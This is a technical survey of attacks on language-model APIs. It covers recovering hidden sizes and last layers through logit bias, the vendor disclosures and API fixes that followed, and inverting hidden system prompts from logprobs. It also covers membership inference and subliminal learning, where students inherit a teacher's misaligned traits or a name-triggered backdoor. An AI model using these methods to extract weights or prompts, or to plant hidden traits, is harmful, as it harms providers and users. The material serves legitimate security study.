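Here y is the logprob that the API returns and z is the original logit. Suppose the toy model's API returns its top two logprobs. For the first prompt, C has the highest logit, 3, and E the lowest, −4. Adding a bias of 10 to E's logit raises it to 6, and the API returns logprobs of −0.07 for E and −3.07 for C. E's logprob minus C's is 3, and subtracting the bias gives −7, which is E's original logit minus C's. Repeating this for the other tokens recovers all the logits up to a constant added to all of them.

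At four tokens per query, measuring the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because the caller can measure logits for the same subset of tokens on every prompt, as long as the subset is larger than the hidden size.

Finlayson and colleagues found that the subspace also lets a caller get full outputs with fewer queries. Once a caller has h independent full outputs, h logits from any new output are enough to calculate the rest. If the toy model gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 0, the new output must be twice the second row of the table minus the first, so C, D and E have logits of 5, −10 and 0. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. The initial set of outputs takes many queries to collect, but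 whoever collects it can share it with others, who then need fewer queries to get full probabilities for training a student or recovering a hidden prompt.

The team at Google DeepMind and its partners also asked how much a provider would have to restrict this API to stop them. They considered one that returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 frees some of its probability, so the top token becomes slightly more likely. If y and y′ are the top token's logprobs before and after the change, the lowered token's original probability was

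p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

In the four-output example from the first section, lowering the second output's logit by 1 raises the top output's probability from 0.83 to 0.89. The formula then gives 0.11 as the second output's original probability.

Removing logprobs altogether doesn't stop the attack either, because the logit bias search described earlier needs only the token the model chooses. The team's best version of this search needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method with five logprobs, and recovered each logit to 18 bits of precision rather than 23.

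### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Queries and cost to find it | Error in last layer | Cost of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million, $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
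| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million, $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million, $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right, and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, using under 20 million queries for ada and under 40 million for babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

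Finlayson and colleagues published a hidden size for gpt-3.5-turbo, but it is less certain. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of the model, for under $1,000. OpenAI's API didn't always return the same logprobs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. The team used the gap between the top two logprobs to identify which copy had produced each output. The singular values of the collected outputs dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers concluded that the hidden size was probably 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could have made the rank look too high.

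The measurement shows only that the hidden size is at most about 4,650. Developers don't always choose powers of two, as the confirmed hidden size of 1,536 for babbage-002 shows. The team also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 are about that large. This estimate depends on the hidden size being 4,096. The total number of parameters could also be much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

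Neither team obtained the rest of the network. The attack depends on the last layer being a single matrix multiplication. The layers below it include non-linear steps, which break the link between rank and size. In their paper, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover a second layer, and in their blog post they answered "Probably not" when considering whether the attack could extend to the whole model. The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, with 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. The researchers knew of no immediate practical consequence of someone recovering this layer. They left open whether such attacks endanger developers any more than ordinary distillation does.

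### Identifying a model from its outputs

The subspace also works as a signature. In every output of the toy model, C equals A + B, D equals −2A and E equals −2B. A set of logits that breaks any of these rules must have come from a different model. The logits of real models follow far more such rules, and two models are very unlikely to share them unless someone deliberately made them match.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on training checkpoints of Pythia 70M. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted only that checkpoint's subspace, and not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it. An auditor could therefore identify the source of a full output without knowing the prompt.

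"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" proposes using the subspace that a model's logits occupy to detect changes that a provider hasn't announced. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the lower layers. If the subspace changes too, the last layer has changed, which suggests that the provider has fine-tuned the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company had used a hidden prompt to disguise it. A matching subspace would be evidence against the company, but a mismatch wouldn't clear it, because a little fine-tuning of the last layer would change the subspace.

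On these grounds, the researchers argue that providers should treat the leak as a feature. Customers could verify which model they are paying for, and knowing the hidden size wouldn't let a competitor copy the model or improve its own. The researchers accept that getting full outputs more cheaply helps with model copying and prompt recovery, but they consider these known threats that the method only makes more efficient. This is the weak point in their argument, because a 25-fold reduction in queries matters to a provider that relies on cost for protection. The provider bears that risk, while most of the benefit goes to customers and auditors.

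This signature is also easy to forge. Anyone who has learned the toy model's rules can pick values for A and B and calculate the others. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter constraint that Carlini's team had noted in an appendix. Normalisation gives the hidden vector a fixed length, so it lies on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid. If the toy model scaled its hidden vectors to length 1, every output would also satisfy A² + B² = 1. The invented output with A = 5 and B = 0 would obey the linear rules but fail this test.

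Outputs from several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to the other models' ellipsoids. This was true even after the researchers adjusted the outputs to fit the other models' subspaces.

A forger must work out the ellipsoid's shape before producing new outputs on it, and no known method avoids this step. For a hidden size of h, this takes h(h+3)/2 outputs from the model, which is five for the toy model and 8.4 million for a hidden size of 4,096. The researchers estimate that collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid then takes time proportional to the sixth power of the hidden size. The researchers fitted one for a model with one million parameters and a hidden size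 of 64. They extrapolate that fitting one for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but warn against taking this figure too seriously.

One proposal is for a provider to give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful output and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the logprobs against the ellipsoid. However, a forger could save genuine outputs and rearrange them into a text that the model never wrote. A verifier might notice this, because the probabilities contain information about the preceding text. The scheme also requires the user to have the logprobs.

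### Signatures from token rankings

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, try to do without probabilities and use only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. The toy model cannot rank A first, B second and C third. C is A + B, so it falls below B only if A is negative, but then D, which is −2A, is positive and ranks above A. In a real model, nearly all rankings are impossible in the same way, and each model has its own set of possible ones.

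The researchers took 100 full rankings from a version of Pythia 70M. After one more training step, the model could no longer produce any of them. The researchers also proved that building a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is at least as hard as NP-hard problems, for which no efficient general method is known. Copying the signature is therefore hard in the worst case, but they don't know how hard it is on average, or whether someone could fake a single ranking without copying the whole set.

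Token rankings also reveal the last layer, at least approximately, because tokens whose logits tend to rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. When Finlayson and colleagues replaced the logits with rank positions, the largest drop in the singular values still came at the hidden size. They also recovered an approximation of Pythia 70M's last layer, which improved as they added more rankings. The theory behind the method assumes that hidden vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, which is only roughly true in practice.

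Limiting the length of the ranking prevents most of this leak. For Pythia 70M, the top 370 tokens were enough to distinguish the model from a close relative about half the time. But the recovered layer matched the model's true last layer less closely than the relative's last layer did until the ranking included about 16,000 tokens. The paper suggests showing as many tokens as the hidden size, which is 512 for this model and 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter Olmo model. That reveals the hidden size but protects the weights. Commercial APIs typically show at most 20 tokens, so a provider would have to reveal much more of the ranking to offer this kind of verification.

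### Countermeasures and the changes to the APIs

Both 2024 papers identify logit bias as the feature to restrict. Finlayson and colleagues considered removing logprobs but judged this insufficient in theory, because a caller can still recover them by searching with logit bias. Removing logit bias would work, since they knew of no other way to rebuild full outputs, but developers would lose a useful feature. Their third option is to train models with an output layer that doesn't confine the logits to a small subspace. This would prevent the attack entirely, but it would require training a new model.

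Carlini and colleagues list more options:

- A provider could disguise the hidden size by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. They made GPT-2 Small look as if its hidden size were 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.
- It could add noise to the logits, though enough noise to stop the attack might make the model less useful.
- It could limit how many biased queries a customer may send for one prompt. It would then have to track queries across all its customers, because an attacker could use many accounts.
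- It could replace logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not produce.
- It could refuse to combine logit bias and logprobs in one request, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

The 2026 work on rankings exposes a weakness in the list of banned tokens. A caller can ask for the most likely token, ban it, and repeat until the whole vocabulary has appeared in order, using one query per token. One of the recovery experiments used 65,536 rankings of Pythia's 50,304 tokens, which would take over 3 billion queries to collect this way. The ban list makes the attack much more expensive and less precise but doesn't rule it out.

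Carlini's team discovered the basic method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They say they built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. After the standard 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logprobs and logit bias together, which the researchers said made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic wasn't vulnerable because its API had never offered logit bias.

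A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that, since 3 March, logit bias had still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. *llm api probs*, a web page that had explained how to rebuild full outputs, now carries a notice that its methods no longer work for this reason. A caller can no longer push a rare token into the top five and read its score. The slower search remains possible wherever logit bias still affects the choice of token. The 2025 work on ellipsoids also relied on such workarounds for its cost estimates.

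In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 logprobs from a single API call, with no logit bias, to work out which number format a model uses for its logits. Each format can represent only certain numbers, so they looked for a constant that, when added to all 20 logprobs, would give numbers the format allows. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

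### Combining the stolen layer with distillation

An attacker who has the last layer might try to copy the rest of the model's abilities by distillation. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage attack of this kind in *Clone What You Can't Steal*. They first recover the last layer from the singular values of the logits, using fewer than 10,000 queries. Then they fix that layer in a student and train the student's other layers to match the teacher's softened probabilities on public text. The unknown matrix G needn't prevent this, because the student can learn hidden vectors that fit the transformed layer.

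A six-layer student, with as many layers as the teacher, had a perplexity 7.3% higher than the teacher's on the WikiText-2 dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The similarity between the two models' hidden vectors was 97.6%. A four-layer student ran 17% faster than the teacher and had a perplexity 10.3% higher. The results were almost the same on a larger collection of text that the students hadn't trained on. The researchers conclude that a cheap attack like this can produce a faithful replica of a production-grade model.

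The experiments don't support so broad a claim. The only teacher was distilGPT-2, an open model with 81 million parameters, and the largest student had 95 million. Each extra layer adds about 7.1 million parameters to a student, so about 39 million of the six-layer student's 81 million lie outside its layers. Nearly all of those are in the matrix that the attacker is assumed to have stolen. The attacker therefore starts with almost half of the model's parameters, but would start with only 0.4% of LLaMA 65B's.

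The teacher also performed very badly in these tests. Its perplexity was 1,826, meaning its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 1,826 equally likely tokens. That corresponds to a loss of 7.5, whereas the 300-million-parameter students in the sampling experiments described earlier had losses of about 2.8. The two sets of tests used different text, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Coming within 7% of such a weak teacher is little evidence that the method could copy a capable one. The similarity between hidden vectors isn't very informative either, since it was above 97% for every student, including the smallest.

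Gharami and colleagues didn't train a comparable student without the recovered layer, so their results can't show whether stealing it helped. Ordinary logit distillation might have done as well. The attack also needs an API that returns unrounded logits for more tokens than the hidden size, which commercial APIs don't do. That would mean hundreds of tokens for a model as small as distilGPT-2 and thousands for a large one. Gharami and colleagues defend this assumption by citing Carlini's team, which they say obtained logits through prompt engineering. That team actually combined logit bias with logprobs, the route that OpenAI and Google had restricted the year before. The second stage also needs the teacher's logits for every training prompt, so the number of queries would rise with the amount of text that the student needs.

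## Recovering hidden prompts and training data from probabilities

The hidden vector that produces a model's logits depends on the whole prompt, including any part the user can't see. Companies that build products on language models often put standing instructions, called a system message, before each customer's question, and many want to keep them secret. Recovering such text from a model's outputs is called language model inversion.

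Two prompts can produce the same next word but different probabilities for the other words, so someone who sees the probabilities can tell the prompts apart even though the text is identical. Suppose a model continues both "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", each time with a probability of 0.9. It might give "a" a probability of 0.03 and "central" 0.001 after the first prompt, but "a" 0.001 and "central" 0.03 after the second.

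A real model has tens of thousands of these smaller probabilities. A 64-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contains at most about 960 bits of information. The hidden vector of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, so it has enough room for the whole prompt. This doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the information, but the synonym test described earlier showed that replacing a single word leaves traces in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

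### Reconstructing a prompt from one distribution

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, an inverter, to turn these traces back into text. They ran prompts from a collection of 2.33 million through Llama 2 7B and recorded the log probability (logprob) of each of the 32,000 possible next tokens. The inverter, a T5 language model with 222 million parameters, learned to write the prompt from these logprobs. T5 takes a sequence of word vectors, each with 768 numbers, so the researchers cut the list of logprobs into 42 pieces and used small networks to convert each piece into a vector.

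On new prompts of the same kind, the inverter recovered 27% word for word. Its average BLEU score was 59, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. For the chat version of Llama 2, it recovered 23% exactly.

The inverter often recovered the form of a prompt but got the names wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* as a similar question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a separate test on prompts containing personal details, the inverter for the base model recovered 76% to 87% of countries, but only 3% to 6% of first names and about 1% of last names. A leaked distribution is therefore more likely to reveal a prompt's topic than the names of the people in it.

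An attacker can also ask the model to repeat its prompt. The best of 20 such requests recovered 37% of prompts exactly from the base model, more than the inverter did. It recovered none exactly from the chat model, which had instructions not to reveal them. Prompts don't seem any harder to recover from larger models. Across four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, BLEU scores differed by about a point or less.

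### How recovery falls with access

The results above assume access to the full distribution. To test inversion when an API returns only the top-k probabilities, Morris and colleagues trained smaller inverters on shorter prompts. These inverters score lower than those in the main experiment even with the full distribution, so only the differences between rows are informative.

| Probabilities visible | BLEU | Token F1 |
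|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |

Token F1 measures how many tokens the two texts have in common, regardless of order. The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, yet hiding the rest cut the BLEU score by almost half. Ten probabilities were no more useful than one, so by this measure, an API that shows 20 logprobs for a single position reveals little about the prompt.

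A caller who can request the probability of any chosen token can rebuild the full distribution one token at a time. If the API returns only the most likely token, the caller can still recover the distribution with the logit bias search described earlier. This takes one query per token for each bit of precision, or 512,000 queries for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits. The caller can get more precision by paying for more queries, so this kind of access protects the prompt mainly by making recovery expensive.

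In simulations with the same number of queries, estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling gave worse reconstructions than the search did, because samples rarely include the unlikely tokens that help identify a prompt. An inverter trained directly on text sampled from the chat model had a BLEU score of 26, compared with 58 from the full distribution, and recovered no prompts exactly.

Returning only text and always choosing the most likely token hides the distribution, because callers can't estimate probabilities by sampling. Morris and colleagues conclude that this is the only foolproof protection, but "foolproof" is too strong. Their own text inverter can recover the gist of a prompt from the model's answer, and no setting can prevent that as long as the answer depends on the prompt.

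### Adding more generation steps

The first inverter used the distribution for only one token. Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), uses the distributions for many tokens in a row. Later distributions can reveal parts of the prompt that the first one doesn't, partly because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, PILS could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear".

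Full distributions for dozens of tokens would be too large to use directly, so PILS compresses them first. Because the distributions lie in the low-dimensional subspace described earlier, PILS keeps only about as many numbers per step as the hidden size. Each number is the difference between one token's logprob and that of a fixed reference token.

The toy model from the previous section, with five tokens and a hidden size of 2, shows why this loses nothing. For a hidden vector (h₁, h₂), the logits of A, B and E are h₁, h₂ and −2h₂. With E as the reference, the two compressed values are

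A − E = h₁ + 2h₂

B − E = 3h₂

For the first prompt these are 5 and 6, which give h₂ = 2 and h₁ = 1, the original hidden vector. An attacker doesn't know the weights and so can't solve these equations, but the two values contain the same information as the hidden vector, and the inverter can learn to use them directly. In practice, PILS keeps 100 more tokens than the hidden size, chosen at random, in case some of them are nearly redundant.

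For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of logprobs per step from 100,277 to about 4,600, so 21 steps need fewer logprobs than one step did before. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. None of the inverters had trained on the code requests or on the prompts that Anthropic collected to study helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Input | Familiar kinds of prompt | Code requests | Anthropic's prompts |
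|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best request to repeat the prompt | Text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O2P, a 2024 inverter | Text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| The 2023 inverter | One full distribution | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS, one step | One compressed distribution | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, 64 steps | 64 compressed distributions | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

With one step, PILS did about as well as the 2023 inverter on familiar prompts, which supports the claim that the compression loses nothing important. Most of its advantage came from using more steps. Giving 32 steps to an inverter trained on 16 even raised its exact recovery of code requests from 23% to 57%. Results for the newer Llama 3 Instruct were lower, at 33% for familiar prompts and 22% for code. Nazir and colleagues suggest that that model's more thorough safety training makes inversion harder.

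System messages, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. On two public collections, PILS had BLEU scores of 8 and 11 and token F1 scores of 38 and 34. Fine-tuning on 50 examples from each collection raised the F1 scores to 51 and 44. At this level, an attacker learns many of the words in a system message but not how they fit together. Nazir and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from revealing these messages. But the improvement from only 50 examples suggests that part of the difficulty came from training the inverter on ordinary instructions. The researchers expect a large, varied collection of real system messages to help considerably.

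Training an inverter takes far more queries than using one. Two million training prompts with 16 steps each would need about 147 billion logprobs from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. At four logprobs per query, the rate OpenAI's API allowed before March 2024, that is 37 billion queries. An attacker could avoid this by training the inverter on a different model, but PILS transfers poorly. An inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat had an F1 score of 38 on familiar prompts when applied to Mistral 7B, while the text-based O2P reached 61. Products built on open models are therefore the most exposed to this attack, because an attacker can train an inverter on a private copy of the model and then needs logprobs from the product only for the prompt they want to recover.

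### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Probabilities can also reveal information about a model's training data. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between attacks that reconstruct training examples and membership inference, which only tests whether a given record was in the training set. Even membership can be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained on patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease.

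Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. The leading method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, measures how much more confident. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it. For each, the attacker calculates

φ = log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the shadow model gives to the record's correct label. The attacker fits a bell curve to each half's values, calculates φ for the target model, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

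Suppose φ averages 4 in the models trained with the record and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.982, then φ is 4, and this value is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not. If the probability were 0.88, φ would be 2, and that value would be 7.4 times as likely if the record was not in the training data. The predicted label would be the same in both cases, so an API that returned only labels would hide the difference.

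LiRA needs shadow models that behave like the target, and these are hard to build when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. In *GLiRA*, Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024) solved this with distillation, training each shadow model to match the target's logits on other data. None of the shadow models trained on the record being tested, so the test was whether the target was unusually confident on that record compared with them.

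The improvement was large on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With 128 shadow models of a different architecture from the target's, LiRA detected 25.8% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With distilled shadow models, detection rose to 45.7%. On the simpler CIFAR-10, it rose only from 7.1% to about 12%. The attack didn't need true logits either, because subtracting the average logprob from each logprob worked well enough. The outputs used to copy a classifier can therefore also help identify its training data. These tests used only image classifiers, and the attack weakened when the attacker's images came from a different source than the target's.

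### Students that expose their teachers' data

Some developers have used distillation to protect privacy. They train a teacher on sensitive data, use it to label public data, and release only a student trained on those labels, so the student never sees a sensitive record. In 2023, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested this protection in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They trained shadow teachers, distilled each into a shadow student, and used the shadow students to calibrate LiRA, an attack that infers whether a record was in the teacher's training data.

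Distillation reduced the attack's average success but gave some records little protection. For the 5% of records that benefited least, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 points on one tabular dataset, and less than 4 on another.

To find out how the information reached the student, the researchers ran the attack using only the teacher's predictions on the student's training images. In one case, they tested whether the teacher had been trained on an image of a red parrot labelled "bird". The teacher's predictions on ten other images were enough to determine this with 73% accuracy. Only two of those ten images showed birds. Most of the others showed objects with similar red colouring, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave these a slightly higher logit for "bird". The useful evidence was mainly in that logit. Because "bird" was usually a wrong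 answer for the ten images, a record of the teacher's top choices would have missed most of the evidence.

This second attack needed thousands of shadow models, and the researchers offer it as an explanation rather than a practical threat. They also found that near-duplicates of the teacher's images in the student's training set increased the leak. Images from unfamiliar classes also increased it, because the teacher spread its probability more evenly across classes for those images.

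Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues extended the question to language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They trained teachers on 5,500 private instruction records, then distilled them into students with six methods, using different records. They measured attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. For students with 1.3 billion parameters, the best attack on each method had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83.

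Training students only on the teacher's text didn't prevent the leak. Students of this size trained that way had an AUC of 0.77, about the same as those trained on probabilities with the usual KL divergence. Reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student less for ignoring the teacher's unlikely outputs, reduced the leak. Some students also repeated private text. For 11% of the records that a teacher had partly memorised, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher did.

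These AUC figures overstate the risk to any one person. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks detected fewer than 2% of training records on average. The teachers had also heavily memorised their small training sets, and the best direct attacks on them reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98. A teacher trained only briefly on each record would probably leak less.

### Protecting stored logits

Developers who save a teacher's outputs for distillation create an archive that is open to both kinds of attack. If the prompts came from customers, deleting the prompts but keeping the logits doesn't make the archive anonymous. An attacker who obtained the archive would have the full distribution for every step, without having to extract it through an API. If the teacher is an open model, or leaked along with the archive, the attacker could also generate unlimited training data for an inverter. Stored logits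 on private prompts therefore need the same access controls and deletion dates as the prompts.

Common ways of saving space don't remove this risk. In Morris and colleagues' tests, 32-bit probabilities improved the BLEU score by only about a point over 16-bit ones, so rounding to 16 bits hides very little. Keeping only the top-k tokens would defeat an inverter that works from a single position, but a distillation archive covers every position in a text. The actual next token will often be among the teacher's most likely ones, so the top-k lists can reveal much of the text without any inverter. Saving probabilities at a high temperature doesn't help, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse the scaling.

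If the teacher trained on sensitive data, an archive of its outputs can reveal that data even when the prompts are public. A student learns about the data only through the teacher's outputs, so anything it reveals was already in the archive. Jagielski and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates of the teacher's data from the student's training set, and suggest training the teacher with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the model. They warn that distillation does little to protect the student's own training data, so a student trained on private prompts can expose them even if the developer keeps the archive secure.

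The same problem affects organisations that train models together without pooling their data. In federated distillation, each participant keeps its records and shares its model's outputs, often on a common set of public examples. Morris and colleagues cite work by Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) showing that sharing image models' outputs in this way can reveal private information. The parrot experiment suggests one reason. The teacher's predictions on other images were enough to reveal what was in its training set, so each participant's shared logits could give the others similar evidence about its private records.

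## Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

Students can also pick up a teacher's preferences and habits through subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt. After training on 10,000 of these answers, it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

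The effect can be large, and harmful traits can pass too. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls. The share of the student's answers that named an owl rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, though it varied widely between runs. When the system prompt made the teacher malicious instead, almost 30% of the student's answers counted as misaligned, up from none before training.

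Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to come from the same base model for a trait to pass between them. A preference for owls, for example, didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers don't encode "owl" in a way that any model could learn.

### The digit experiment and its theory

Subliminal learning doesn't require a language model. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on the MNIST digits. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits using only the ten class logits. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match its probabilities for the three auxiliary outputs on images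 of random noise.

The student never trained on a digit, a label or a class logit, but over 100 runs it classified an average of 55% of the test digits correctly, with a range from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. Training on the auxiliary logits can't change the weights that connect the last hidden layer to the class logits, so those weights kept their random starting values. All the improvement came from changes to the hidden layers, which both sets of outputs share.

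Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher and takes one small enough gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs, it can't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The argument is easiest to follow with a squared-error loss, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses in a similar digit experiment with 20 auxiliary outputs. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about Jd. A student that tries to close this gap with learning rate η changes its own parameters by

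ηJᵀJd

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. The teacher's change d lowered the teacher's own training loss, so a small student step that overlaps with d lowers that loss too.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its only visible output is their sum. Training changes the teacher's parameters by 0.3 and −0.1, so its output rises by 0.2. Training the student to match that rise increases both of its parameters by 0.2η. The second parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap is still positive: η(0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.04η. If the teacher's parameters had changed by 0.1 and −0.1, its output would have stayed the same and the student's parameters would not have changed. If the student started from different parameters, it would have a different J, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

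The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured how much the imitation gradient overlapped with the gradient for recognising digits throughout training. The overlap was positive in 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. They then repeated the training and removed the overlapping part from every step where the overlap was positive. The student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the skill had come from many small overlaps in the same direction.

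### Skills, backdoors and cheating at chess

A preference for owls is a simple trait that one line in a system prompt can give a model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits can pass to a student in the same way in *Beyond Owls* (2026). For their first test, they invented a skill that no model could already have. They built a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict its outputs.

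This teacher needed 50,000 examples to reach an R² of 0.92. R² is the share of variation in the outputs that the predictions explain, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. A linear formula fitted to the examples scored 0.27. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. The researchers discarded any text that contained digits or words from the task's prompt.

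The teacher's probabilities could still include tokens that never appeared in the text. At each position, the researchers took the 32 most likely tokens and removed digits, number words such as "seven", sign words such as "minus" and words from the task's prompt. They then rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If the teacher gave "river" a probability of 0.5, "stone" 0.3, "seven" 0.15 and "7" 0.05, the student's targets would be 0.625 for "river" and 0.375 for "stone". This hides the probability of the removed tokens but keeps the ratio between "river" and "stone" at 5 to 3. Any trace of the skill had to be in such ratios and in which permitted tokens were among the top 32.

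A student trained on these filtered probabilities reached an R² of 0.38. A second student, trained with the same settings but only on the words the teacher had written, scored 0.00. It still learned the format, since all its answers were four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of the original model's.

The 0.38 was the best of three results. For two other random networks, students trained on probabilities scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas' 0.27 and 0.26. But all three students beat the formula on one output that it predicted poorly, so they had learned something non-linear. The experiment shows that probabilities can transmit a new skill, but only part of it. It doesn't rule out that text could too, because the comparison used a single training configuration.

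Training on text alone was enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. In an earlier version of the test, a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, learned nothing about counting from the Qwen teacher's answers, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on the task directly.

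The second kind of trait was a backdoor. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and its students trained on 90,000 of them. The targets were the teacher's top 32 probabilities, restricted to the 29 tokens that can occur in such sequences. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of the others. The 23.5% is an average over three students with different teachers, whose rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The students also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts containing female names that the teacher hadn't trained on.

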